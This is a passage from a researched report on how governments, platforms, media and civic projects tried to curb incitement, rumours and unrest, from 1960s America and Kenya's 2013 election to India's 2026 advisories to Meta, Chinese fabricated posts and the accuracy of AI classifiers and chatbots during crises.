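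The chair of the Commons science and technology committee then asked about misinformation, which she said had played a distressing part in Belfast. Narayan said that it was "very much under consideration" and that he had discussed the categories of harm with Ofcom. If ministers extend the protocol to lawful falsehoods, someone will have to decide during a riot what is false. That is easy when the claim is an invented name and the police know the real one, but much harder when the claim is that an officer pushed a man who then died and the only official account comes from the officer's colleagues.

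### India, October 2026

During a protest against the authorities, India's government asked platforms about the balance of opinion in people's feeds, not just about posts that were illegal or false.

On 10 October 2026, opposition parties and the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP), a political pressure group, called protests in Delhi. They wanted the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, to resign over a revision of the electoral rolls that they said had illegally removed 130 million people. Police fortified the city and detained thousands, according to *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) by SFLC.in, an Indian legal organisation that works on digital rights. Authorities also cut the internet in parts of the city.

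The government wrote to platforms twice in three days. Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026) reports that on 8 October the IT ministry advised all large platforms to prioritise complaints from the police and other authorised bodies about unlawful content related to the protests. The ministry also asked for labels on AI-generated pictures that appeared to show current events, which was sensible. Its idea of unlawful content was broader than the term suggests. Its stated concern was information that was "false, misleading, manipulated or presented out of context", which can include lawful material such as a misleading five-year-old photograph of a crowd.

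The second advisory, dated 10 October, went to Meta alone. Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms To Curb Misleading Content* (2026) carries the news agency PTI's account of it. The ministry asked Meta to:

- review its ranking so that it did not disproportionately amplify misleading, manipulated or out-of-context posts;
- avoid showing users too much of a "single or limited set of narratives", and try to offer a diversity of credible information;
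- find and escalate posts that were spreading quickly and might cause widespread confusion, fear, violence or disorder;
- add context to pictures and videos of public events whose date, place or authenticity was unclear.

IANS's *Govt asks Meta to review Facebook and Instagram recommendation systems* (2026) reports that the government asked Meta to act immediately and tell it what had been done. The ministry also wanted Meta to add context to "unverified claims" about police action. Almost every first report of police violence is unverified, and often only the police can confirm it officially. If a woman films officers dragging her brother into a van, a label saying the authorities have not confirmed the incident would be accurate, but it would also make her sound unreliable, and her family may find that hard to correct later.

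The advisory named no event. Ministry sources told PTI that government agencies had reported that Meta's platforms were not promoting all narratives equally and seemed to favour one kind of content. That could be true, since feeds that reward comments and shares may well favour angry posts over an election official's explanation of a form. A foreign company also has no obvious right to tilt an argument about Indian elections. But the ministry does not appear to have published the agencies' reports, so nobody can check how they measured the imbalance or which side it favoured.

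Meta had good reasons not to treat the advisory as optional. Indian law protects platforms from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions, a protection known as safe harbour. In July, the government had summoned Meta's executives over algorithmic bias and public order. It had also warned that the company could lose its safe harbour if it failed to act on child sexual abuse material, according to NDTV's *Meta global team summoned by India over algorithmic bias*. The summons came days after Meta withheld a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Meta called this a mistake and apologised.

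NDTV's *Meta's Indian Dilemma* reports that by August the two sides were discussing whether Meta's use of recommendation systems might itself affect its legal protection. That month, government sources denied having ordered a blanket overhaul of the algorithm, according to Outlook Business' *India vs Meta* (2026). The October advisory does not strictly contradict them, because it requested a review of ranking rather than ordering a replacement, but a company whose legal protection is under discussion may see little difference between a request and an order.

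### Which posts did Meta restrict?

While the ministry was asking about ranking, Meta was also hiding individual posts from users in India. *Now, Meta restricts reportage on Delhi Police crackdown on protesters* (Ali, 2026) names four news outlets and two independent journalists whose coverage Meta restricted. Meta cited India's IT Rules. SFLC.in lists opposition politicians, activists and people who make videos for a living among those affected. *Shrinking reach, silent bans* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that SFLC.in's data show a sharp rise in Instagram restrictions in October, and that affected users said they received little explanation.

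Earlier cases suggest that such restrictions can go well beyond preventing violence. Alt News' *Government orders trigger sweeping Instagram censorship days after CJP protest* (2026) reports that in August the CJP's spokesperson, Saurav Das, found that Instagram had restricted two of his posts in India. One was about travelling to a peaceful protest in Bengaluru, and the other was about the police giving permission for a demonstration in Delhi.

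In November, SFLC.in (2026) objected to takedown requests against its X account and its posts documenting censorship. If such a request succeeded, it would be harder to find out about other takedown requests.

Many of these requests pass through Sahyog, an online portal run by the home ministry. It lets a range of agencies and state governments send takedown notices directly to platforms, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, criticises the lack of hearings, independent review and public disclosure. SFLC.in argues that Sahyog notices lack the safeguards of Section 69A, the part of India's IT Act that lets the government block content. Defenders can reasonably reply that hearings take time, and that a post urging people to burn down a shop may need to be removed within the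 hour. That would justify holding the hearing after the removal, but not skipping it.

The number of restrictions has risen enormously. Surya and Usmani, in *Blocked, never told why*, give these figures from Meta's own reports:

| Period | Items Meta restricted in India |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 28,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 41,400 |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million |

The last figure is 194 times the first. It covers every subject, and its period ended more than three months before the October protests, so it doesn't show how Meta treated them. Part of the increase may come from a change in method. RSF's *India* (2026) quotes The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, which reported in April that India had joined a small group of countries where Facebook and Instagram "automatically restrict content, at scale". A notice that might affect one post when people handle it might affect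 thousands when software looks for copies.

The government says that most takedowns over the past two years, across platforms, concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Surya and Usmani compare this with an SFLC.in analysis, which found that most content taken down after a youth-led protest earlier in 2026 was political. Both statements could be true, because they cover different periods and sets of posts. SFLC.in's sample may also over-represent political posts, because journalists whose posts are removed are much more likely than fraudsters to tell a digital rights group.

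Still, the government's explanation does not fit Meta's figure well. Meta's count of local restrictions is meant for posts that may break a country's law but do not break Meta's own rules. Child abuse material and scams do break those rules, so Meta should normally remove them worldwide and count them elsewhere. According to IANS, Meta reported removing 5.3 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in India in the same six months. That number is close to the 5.44 million but should be separate from it. Meta could settle the matter by publishing a sample of the restricted posts, with private details removed, and the law cited for each.

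All of this evidence is about posts that Meta restricted. If Meta also changed its ranking because of the October advisory, users would have received no notice to photograph and share. In November, Meta announced changes to how Instagram recommends suggestive and violent posts in India, but the announcement doesn't show what Meta did about "narratives".

### What would a balanced feed look like?

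The British and Indian governments each made both kinds of request, so the difference is not simply one between countries.

| Request | What officials wanted dealt with | Could an outsider check whether a post qualified? |
|---|---|---|
| British unit's emails, 2024 | Posts on migration, asylum hotels and two-tier policing | Hardly; whether a post raises tension is a matter of opinion |
| Ofcom's letter, June 2026 | Illegal posts connected with the Belfast riots | Yes, against published law, though some cases are difficult |
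| India's advisory to large platforms, 8 October 2026 | "Unlawful" posts about the protests, including misleading ones | Partly, if the authority names the law and the post |
| India's advisory to Meta, 10 October 2026 | Misleading posts, fast-spreading posts and the mix of narratives | Often for a misleading picture, but not for the mix |

A government can be wrong that a post is illegal, but people can contest its request. The author can say the post was a joke, and a judge can compare the post with the law. People can't contest a request for balance in the same way, because it depends on what the right mix of posts would be.

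Suppose Port Ansel's users write 100 posts about the police on Saturday night, 90 criticising them and 10 defending them. A feed has room for 20 posts, and the ordinary ranking picks 19 critical ones and one that defends the police. The police complain that users are seeing a limited set of narratives.

The platform could show posts in proportion to what people wrote, with 18 critical posts and two defences, but that would barely change anything. It could instead give each side ten places. All ten defences would then appear, but only ten of the 90 criticisms, so a post defending the police would be nine times as likely to reach the user as one criticising them. Or the platform could favour "credible" sources. If it counts official statements as credible, the first account people see of the deaths in the cells will come from the police who ran them.

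Each of these feeds is balanced by some standard. None requires the platform to remove a post or lie, and the police could ask for whichever suited them without saying which side they wanted to help. A newspaper editor faces the same choice every day, but readers can see the front page and buy another paper. When feeds are personalised, nobody can see everything the platform showed the city.

Wanting balance can also be reasonable. Someone who has seen 19 videos of police violence may wrongly conclude that the whole city is under attack. The Telegraph (2026) reported that in June 2026 the British government said it was considering making platforms give more prominence to the BBC and other public broadcasters, partly to combat misinformation. Jim Jordan, who chairs the US House committee that had obtained the emails, called the plan a major threat to online speech. The plan would still favour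 some speakers over others, but ministers proposed it openly and not in response to a particular riot, and the public can argue about which broadcasters should be included.

India's ministry sent its request to one company on the day of a protest against the election authorities, and the public learned of it from the press about a week later. Even a fair-minded official would struggle with such a request, because fast-spreading posts that might cause "public confusion" would include a false report that police had shot someone but could also include a true report that thousands of voters at the polls couldn't find their names on the voter list.

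## What happened when authorities promoted reassurance or distraction instead?

Authorities can also try to calm a city without interfering with anyone's posts, by correcting rumours, appealing for peace or giving people something else to watch.

With any such message, it matters whether people know who is behind it and whether it is true. In Port Ansel, the hospital could post the film of the student under its own name, which would be open and true. The mayor could secretly pay popular accounts to chat about a football match. The match would be real, but people wouldn't know the mayor was behind the posts. Or the police chief could openly make a false claim by announcing on television that an inquiry had cleared his officers when none had taken place.

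### James Brown in Boston

Martin Luther King's murder on 4 April 1968 set off riots in more than 100 American cities. The soul singer James Brown was due to perform at the Boston Garden the next evening, and the mayor, Kevin White, wanted to cancel the concert. Tom Atkins, the only Black member of the city council, told him that cancelling would be more dangerous than going ahead. According to WGBH's *Remembering the James Brown Concert That Calmed Boston* (2018), Atkins warned that 14,000 young people would arrive to find a notice on the door.

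White gave way. One of his staff then suggested that WGBH, the local public broadcaster, show the concert live so that people could watch it at home. Brown objected that nobody would buy a ticket for something free on television. He also stood to lose about $60,000 because of an agreement over another televised concert, and White agreed to cover the loss.

The city was open about its part in the evening. GBH's *James Brown At The Boston Garden*, an archive record of the broadcast, describes White coming on stage and urging the crowd to respect King's legacy. When fans later climbed onto the stage and police moved in, Brown asked the officers to step back and talked to the fans himself.

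Boston had little violence that night. In *Barney Frank Looks Back On Boston's Reaction To The MLK Assassination* (2018), an interview with one of White's former aides, WBUR gives the concert most of the credit. Halperin, in *Soothing the City with Soul*, also thinks it kept people at home, but mentions scattered violence and several suspicious fires. Halperin adds that Black volunteers, who had organised patrols after riots in the city the year before, were out on the streets and may also have helped keep the calm.

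Televising James Brown's concert plausibly kept some people from throwing stones, but nobody can say how much it added to the effect of the patrols. Atkins's advice to let the concert go ahead, which White followed, may have mattered more than the broadcast. Cancelling would have given thousands of grieving young people a fresh insult and put them all in the same place.

### A number to call about rumours

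After the riots of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission to explain them. In *Control of Disorder*, a chapter of its 1968 report, the commission found that rumours had significantly worsened more than 65% of the disorders it studied. It recommended setting up offices to collect rumours, check them and circulate the facts, as Chicago had already tried, and suggested that they might work best outside police departments.

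At least 97 cities experimented with rumour control centres, according to *Det(riot)ers* (Pimentel, 2020), a history of Detroit's centre. The Detroit centre opened in March 1968, when a strike had shut the city's two main newspapers. Staff logged each call, checked the story against their maps and files, and rang the caller back.

This could work very well when there was something to check. TIME magazine describes a caller who told Seattle's centre that a gang of young Black men was standing on a corner with clubs, when they were a junior baseball team waiting for a bus.

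Many callers instead passed on predictions. In March, one woman in Detroit reported that a riot would start on 1 July, which nobody could yet check. She had heard it from a neighbour, who had heard it from an aunt, and the chain went back to somebody's cleaner. Staff had a prepared reply for such calls, saying that no facts supported the rumour and that repeating it did not serve the public good. The reply was honest, but it probably did little to reassure a caller who was already frightened.

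Detroit's centre took 1,399 calls on 7 April, three days after King's murder. From August to December it averaged 1.3 a day. Pimentel thinks calls fell partly because the newspapers came back in August. They may also have fallen because police officers answered the phones on evenings and weekends, and some callers complained that the officers were abrupt.

The director of the centre reported that most calls came from the mainly white suburbs. The Kerner Commission found that almost all the deaths, injuries and damage in the 1967 riots had occurred in Black neighbourhoods, so the centre was mostly reassuring people who lived far from any likely riot. Reassuring them has some value, since frightened people buy guns and demand soldiers, but it is different from calming the people who might be in the street.

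Los Angeles had a centre that Black residents had more reason to trust. Celes King III and Luther Fuller, local activists in the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, founded it in 1968 because they thought Black people did not believe the white press. CityLab (2015) reports that the centre was independent of the city government and relied on donations and volunteers, who went to crime scenes to find out what had happened.

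KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018) includes a more basic complaint from critics, that city leaders were trying to suppress rumours rather than deal with the racism behind the uprisings. A city could do both, but a phone line costs far less than decent housing, so a mayor may be tempted to provide only the phone line.

No one established whether the centres prevented violence. In 1970 the Justice Department commissioned a survey of 45 large cities. The survey acknowledged that it had not evaluated the centres' effectiveness, but "intuitively concluded" that a centre was probably worth having in tense times.

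### Keeping riots off the air

American officials also tried to calm cities by asking journalists to delay their reports. In 1967, TIME reported that the Justice Department was negotiating voluntary guidelines with newspapers, broadcasters and police in twelve cities. Officials worried, with some reason, that live bulletins drew crowds to riots.

TIME's *Broadcasting* describes how some stations handled riots that summer. Milwaukee's three television stations agreed to hold back news of a riot overnight. They also filmed, but did not broadcast, a press conference at which an activist falsely claimed that police had shot an innocent Black man dead. In Detroit, television stations reported nothing about the violence for twelve hours.

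Detroit's riot became one of the worst in American history despite the television blackout. It began after police raided an illegal bar at about 3:30 a.m. Looting was under way by 8, and by early evening the city had called in the National Guard. Over the following days, 43 people died. The blackout did not contain the riot, though even more people might have joined in if they had seen it on television.

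The Kerner Commission's research suggests why. *The Communications Media, Ironically, Have Failed to Communicate*, History Matters' partial reprint of the commission's chapter on the media, cites interviews with 567 residents of poor Black neighbourhoods in seven cities, including Detroit, 79% of whom had first heard about the riot in their own city by word of mouth. Keeping the news off television would mainly have kept it from people further away.

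The commission called it "imprudent and even dangerous" to play down riots in the hope of reducing violence. It argued that word would spread anyway, and that people who noticed the gaps in coverage would trust journalists less and rumours more.

The Kerner Commission had expected to find that television had sensationalised the riots, but its researchers judged 494 of 837 television sequences calm and only 262 emotional. Some of the worst errors came from officials. At the height of the Detroit riot, news reports repeated city authorities' estimate of over $500 million in damage, when the true figure was $40 million to $45 million. Waiting for official confirmation would not have kept a newsroom from publishing that mistake.

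### Peace and the vote count in Kenya

Kenyan editors relied on official figures in the 2013 presidential election. The previous one, in December 2007, had ended in a disputed count and two months of ethnic violence that killed more than 1,100 people. *Bridging Theory and Practice*, a paper from the BBC's development charity, describes the media as complicit in that violence. Before the March 2013 election, journalists received training and new reporting guidelines, and the media heavily emphasized messages of peace. Odhiambo (2017), in *The Role of the Media in Promoting Peace During Elections in Africa*, credits these and other reforms with a more peaceful vote.

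Editors also withheld some news. On 3 March, the day before the vote, attackers killed 12 people in Mombasa County, including several police officers. *Reporting Kenya's elections* describes how editors unanimously decided not to report the killings, because the news might inflame tensions. A voter in Mombasa might reasonably have wanted to know about the killings before going to vote.

The second decision had larger consequences. Free Speech Debate's *From incitement to self-censorship* reports that media organisations agreed to publish only the results announced by the electoral commission, and not to report directly from polling stations and constituencies. Outsiders use local results to check a national total. If a polling station announces 400 votes for a candidate and the commission records 480, a reporter who was there can question the difference.

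Uhuru Kenyatta needed more than half of the vote to avoid a run-off in Kenya's 2013 presidential election, and the commission gave him 50.07%. Long, Kanyinga and colleagues (2013), in *Kenya's 2013 Election*, describe clear irregularities in the count and put him fewer than 9,000 votes above the threshold, out of 12.3 million cast. If officials had wrongly credited him with that many votes, Kenya should have held a second round. This does not show that they did, but journalists had reason to investigate, and most did not.

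Some were furious about it. Kamadi's *A crisis of credibility* quotes a newspaper journalist who wrote on Facebook: "As the media, we failed Kenya in 2007 and 2013." Kantai's *Manufacturing the post-election peace*, a reporter's diary of the election, argues that keeping the peace had taken priority over finding out what voters wanted. Critics call this a "peaceocracy", which The Star's *Are peace messages undermining real democracy* (2022) explains as using fear of violence as an excuse to repress people who might cause disorder, even when their grievances are genuine.

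The editors' caution was understandable. A disputed count had led to massacres five years earlier, and some editors must have felt responsible. Kofi Annan, who had negotiated the end of that violence, praised the media's contribution to peace in 2013. Issack Hassan did too, but he chaired the electoral commission and had an interest in journalists not checking its figures.

It is much harder to say whether peace messaging prevented violence, because so much else had changed. Kenyatta and his running mate, William Ruto, were now allies, although their ethnic communities had fought each other after the 2007 vote. The International Criminal Court was prosecuting both men over that violence, which gave politicians a reason to be careful. Local peace committees were working around the country. Raila Odinga, the runner-up, took his complaint to a reformed Supreme Court and accepted its ruling when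 he lost.

Taking disputes to Kenya's Supreme Court may also keep the peace better than silence does. In 2017 the court annulled Kenyatta's re-election because of irregularities, including in how officials had transmitted the results. People who doubt a count need somewhere to challenge it, and journalists who collect local results provide some of the evidence.

### "Are you sure?" in the Tana Delta

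Another Kenyan project tried to lower tension by checking whether frightening stories were true. In the Tana Delta, a rural area near the coast, massacres between Orma herders and Pokomo farmers killed about 170 people from August 2012 to January 2013. The area had no local media. *Una Hakika Phase 1 Results* (2015), by the Canadian organisation The Sentinel Project, describes rumours that ranged from cattle trampling crops to outsiders supplying thousands of weapons.

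The Sentinel Project launched Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?", in October 2013. Boyd, Green and colleagues (2015), in *Una Hakika*, the project's own evaluation, explain how it handled a rumour:

1. Somebody reports it by text message or phone call, or through one of 200 trained volunteers. Staff record it in a database with its location, and give priority to rumours that might lead to violence.
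2. Staff ask people who are likely to know, using several sources if possible. Police may know most about a shooting, while a local charity may know more about a remote village.
3. They send the answer back to the places that reported the rumour, usually in the same way it arrived. For a very dangerous rumour, they may ask a chief or religious leader to deliver the answer.

In August 2015, people in the village of Nduru reported that a fisherman was missing and feared murdered. Over five days, people in ten villages, mostly along roads, reported the story. By the fifth day, searchers had found his body. The local government used Una Hakika to tell people what was known and to appeal for calm.

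The rumour had been at least partly true, which is the hardest case for a service meant to reduce tension. Una Hakika did not deny true stories, but it softened them in three ways. Staff sometimes waited a little before answering, to let tempers cool and to consult local leaders. They added context, for example by explaining that a reported battle had been a fight between two men. They also replied only to villages that had already heard the story, in case people elsewhere remembered the alarming part and forgot the correction.

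Adding context makes a message more accurate, and limiting who receives it seems sensible when the danger has passed. Delaying it is riskier, because an hour without warning could get people killed if attackers are moving from one village to the next. Subscribers might also learn that false rumours are denied quickly while true ones take longer, and start to treat a slow answer as confirmation.

Some villagers also spread false reports so that the government would send police to watch their rivals or protect their own village. In March 2015, reports of strangers planting bombs near Ngao, a Pokomo village, led to a police camp nearby. An Orma village then reported that the government was siding with Ngao. Boyd and colleagues sensibly warn against dismissing such reports, because even a false one can be a sign that a village is afraid.

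In the evaluation's text-message survey, subscribers gave the service 8.53 out of 10 for helping to prevent the spread of rumours. The lowest score was 7.43, for impartiality. The team also surveyed twelve villages in January 2014 and September 2015. By the second survey, news from neighbouring villages was arriving three to four days sooner, and more people said they tried to check doubtful stories.

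These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Only 28% of subscribers answered the text-message survey. In some villages, chiefs called a meeting and people volunteered to be interviewed, so those who already liked the project may have been the first to volunteer. The study had no comparison villages without the service, and the people who ran the project also evaluated it. Boyd and colleagues caution that the changes do not establish cause and effect.

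The evidence that Una Hakika reduced violence is even weaker. Ethnic violence stayed well below the level of 2012, but the massacres had ended nine months before the project began, after the government sent in a large security force. In late summer 2015, a land dispute still led to revenge attacks and several murders. The remaining evidence is testimony. For example, Kode Komora, a volunteer, told the German broadcaster DW that people no longer panicked in the same way.

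The project's software has since spread to the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, where it has more than 27,000 subscribers, according to Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*. The organization's *The Sentinel Project Case Study* (2025) reports that the evaluation of the 2020 to 2022 funding period judged the work a success, citing the number of subscribers and the software updates, neither of which measures violence.

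### Changing the subject in China

Una Hakika addressed the rumour directly and said who was answering. Chinese officials have often hidden who was writing and avoided the subject altogether.

The best evidence comes from leaked emails, dated 2013 and 2014, from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed them in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017). The emails contained nearly 44,000 posts that government employees had written as if they were ordinary citizens. The employees had emailed copies to the office as proof of their work.

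These writers are known as the "50 cent party" because of a rumour about their pay. King, Pan and Roberts found that about 80% of the writers' posts were cheerleading, such as praise for China, its martyrs or its future. Almost none argued with the government's critics, though many people had assumed that was how the writers spent their time. The cheerleading came in bursts, some of which followed unrest, including deadly riots in the Xinjiang region in June 2013.

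To find out whether other places did the same, the researchers identified accounts elsewhere that resembled those in the leak. They used pseudonyms to ask the account holders if they had experience guiding public opinion online. Nearly six in ten said yes, about the same share as among writers the leak had exposed.

King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China. They scaled this figure up from Zhanggong, so it depends on the district being reasonably typical. More than half of the posts would be on government websites. On commercial social media, they would make up about one post in 178 over the year, but a larger share on the days when they are concentrated.

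Changing the subject may draw attention away from a criticism that arguing would highlight. Suppose Port Ansel's residents write 1,000 posts in an hour, 300 of them about the deaths in custody. If officials secretly add 2,000 posts about football, the share of posts about the deaths falls from 30% to 10% without any being removed. This works best where people see the newest posts first. In a feed that favors posts with many replies, few people might see 2,000 dull posts.

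King, Pan and Roberts show what officials did and make a good case that they did it because the government fears collective action more than it fears complaints. The researchers did not measure whether any protest or riot was smaller as a result.

Officials have also tried to improve the mood online by removing negative posts. In September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a two-month campaign against posts that "maliciously" stir up negative emotions. Its targets included hostility between social groups, invented disasters and encouragement of violence, which many governments would worry about, but also excessive pessimism, such as claims that hard work or studying is useless. Some pessimistic posts may be accurate, as when an unemployed graduate writes that her degree was a waste of money.

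Zhanggong's posts took hundreds of hours of office work. A language model can write as many in minutes, each worded differently, and can also read what people are posting and report changes in mood. *The Party's AI*, a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, describes how Chinese companies are building AI into censorship. It also describes work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which would help the authorities follow opinion in communities whose languages their existing tools handle badly.

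OpenAI's threat reports describe some of the people doing this work, whose accounts the company banned for misuse. In February 2025, it reported that users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a monitoring tool. They claimed the tool searched Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and sent reports to Chinese authorities. In June, it described a network that used ChatGPT to write comments in bulk for TikTok, X and other sites, and to draft a review of the network's performance. In February 2026, it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose reports mentioned hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts working against the government's critics.

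These reports show intent and some activity, but OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, which it does not offer in China. Most of what it has found was therefore aimed at audiences abroad, and much of it had few real readers. An operation to calm a Chinese city would more likely use a Chinese model, and outsiders might never hear of it. Neither ASPI nor OpenAI has shown that AI-written posts reduced unrest anywhere. How well AI persuades people in experiments is a separate question.

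### Open, true and incomplete

The cases differ much more in honesty than in the strength of the evidence that they worked.

| Case | Did people know who was behind it? | Was it true? | Evidence of an effect on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston concert, 1968 | Yes | Yes | One mostly calm night, with volunteer patrols also on the streets |
| American rumour centres | Yes | Usually, when staff could check | Anecdotes only |
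| Delayed riot news, 1967 | Viewers could not tell that stations were holding back news | Yes, but incomplete | Detroit's riot grew during the silence |
| Kenya's election, 2013 | Yes for the peace messages, less so for what editors withheld | Incomplete | A calmer election, with several other likely causes |
| Una Hakika | Yes | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Less ethnic violence, but most of the fall came before the project |
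| Chinese government posts | No | Mostly praise, which is hard to call true or false | None measured |

Kenya's editors could have published only sentences that passed both tests and still left voters unable to judge the count. Port Ansel's hospital film has the same weakness. It is open and true, and everyone who saw the rumour should see it, but it addresses only whether the student is alive. If the platform shows the film in place of posts asking about the two earlier deaths, the mayor will have changed the subject as the officials of Zhanggong did, but without false or anonymous posts.

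## Can AI spot incitement and lower hostility?

A platform has to find the relevant posts among millions of others before it can take down the address of the flats in Port Ansel or show the hospital's film to everyone who saw the rumour. Finding them is hard even with a classifier that is nearly always right, because the posts that matter most are so rare.

### Over a hundred false alarms for each real threat

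Suppose people in and around Port Ansel write 10 million posts over the weekend, and one in 10,000 incites violence. The platform's classifier catches 90% of the inciting posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 inciting posts. But it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 posts, or 99,990, so fewer than one in a hundred of the posts it flags is incitement. Deleting everything it flags would remove about 111 innocent posts for each inciting one. Moderators who can check 1,000 posts an hour would need more than four days to review them all, which is too late to stop the men coming with petrol at eleven.

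The trouble comes from the base rate, meaning how common incitement is. If the unrest made incitement ten times as common, the same classifier would flag about 9,000 inciting posts and still about 100,000 innocent ones, so one flag in twelve would be right. Cutting the share of innocent posts that are flagged from 1% to 0.1% would help just as much. A crisis could therefore make the flags more trustworthy, provided that it did not also make the classifier less accurate.

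Real figures are close to the invented ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025%, or one in 4,000, were violent hate speech. No tool they tested could catch most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless material. The tools included GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released three years after the tweets were posted. Newer models may do better, but the human labellers agreed only moderately on borderline cases, so no model's labels could match all of theirs. They agreed most about extreme hate, which is encouraging for detecting threats.

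The tools were much better at ranking posts than at classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. A moderator reading those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using AI to choose which posts people check first, and leaving the decision about each post to people. But if incitement in Port Ansel followed the same pattern, moderators would have to read 320,000 posts to find half of it.

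Staffing then matters a lot. In a simulation where moderators first reviewed hateful tweets with many early reactions, the number of moderators X reported having would have prevented only about a quarter of people's exposure to hate. About 1,000 moderators could have prevented most of it in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue. The simulation assumes that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, which is harder during a riot.

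Removal was also a weak point. Five months after that day in 2022, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest.

### What unrest does to a classifier

Laboratory test scores can greatly overstate how well detection tools work on real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared tools using average precision, a score that rises towards 100% as a tool ranks more of the hateful posts above the rest. The tools averaged 87% on test sentences written by researchers for the purpose, 40% on academic collections of posts and 9% on a random sample of tweets. Part of that fall is again due to the base rate, since hate is far more common in the test collections than in a real feed. But the tools also confused hate with ordinary swearing and with posts that merely mentioned hate, such as a high-scoring tweet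 in which someone asked whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians subhuman.

During unrest, many more people quote threats, including journalists, witnesses and frightened neighbours. A classifier could mistake a warning such as "They say they'll burn the flats on Mill Street at eleven, get out now" for a threat.

AI can also easily miss dangerous posts. In the study of Koo, most of the Ram hashtags that tended to precede attacks were not hate speech, so even a perfect hate-speech detector would not have flagged them. *NLP for Social Good* (2025), a survey of language technology, notes that threats in conflicts are often coded or euphemistic, and that a wrong label can expose activists or make violence look legitimate.

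Both kinds of mistake are more common in some languages than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, using hateful and harmless sentences that shared much of their wording. For example, the same slur might appear once as an insult and once as a term of affection among members of the group it targets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at telling the hateful sentences from the harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

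Sabadin and colleagues think both mistakes happen because the systems react to words instead of to what people are doing with them. In one language, one of the five systems both flagged the largest amount of harmless speech and missed the most hate. Lowering its threshold for that language would catch more hate but silence even more of the people it was supposed to protect. A system that recognised acts, such as threatening someone or telling a crowd where to go, might transfer better between languages, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

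Language models should handle new slang better than older classifiers. Someone still has to notice a new code word, but a moderator can then explain it to a language model in a sentence, while an older classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes HateGuard, a system that used GPT-4 to adapt quickly to new hateful terms on Twitter. It scored between 90% and 99% on a measure that combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flags that were correct. The paper also cites research in which commercial language models applied written rules about as well as human moderators. But one test set it describes had 144 rule-breaking posts and 600 acceptable ones, a far higher share of rule-breaking posts than one in 10,000.

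A platform might also use AI to work out what is happening in the street, where it matters who is accused of the violence. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave six models short descriptions of events in Nigeria and Cameroon and compared their labels with those of ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world. Four small general-purpose models chose the right label for between 62% and 79% of events. Two models that the researchers had trained on about 81,000 African conflict events got 94% to 97% right, so local data helped a lot.

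Mistral, one of the general models, recognised violence against civilians in Nigeria 22.5 percentage points less often when the army, police or other state forces were responsible. It showed no clear gap in Cameroon. Adding phrases that made an armed group sound less legitimate also changed up to two-thirds of a general model's answers about Cameroon and up to a third of those about Nigeria.

Those four models were small, and larger ones may be more consistent. But small models cost less to run, which matters when a company has to process millions of posts an hour. If the police in Port Ansel shot a marcher, a platform using a model like Mistral might be slower to recognise the shooting as violence than if a gang had done it.

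### Asking a chatbot during a riot

Many people now ask an AI assistant what is true instead of searching their feeds, and they do so most when the truth is hardest to establish. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, posts on X mentioning its assistant, Grok, rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

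Grok has made serious mistakes about unrest. In June 2025, President Trump sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids, and Governor Newsom posted photographs of the troops sleeping on a floor. The photographs were genuine, but Grok told users who asked about them that they probably came from Afghanistan, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* describes how Grok gave wrong answers later that year about television footage of the "No Kings" protests against Trump, and how American politicians repeated them.

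AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that after a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, Grok misidentified a man who had saved lives and falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries. In a city close to communal violence, naming the wrong man could get him killed.

An assistant can also give different communities different versions of events. The Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh found that Grok's answers about war footage in 2026 were inconsistent between Persian and English. Two neighbours in a divided city could ask about the same video in different languages, get different answers and each conclude that the other was lying.

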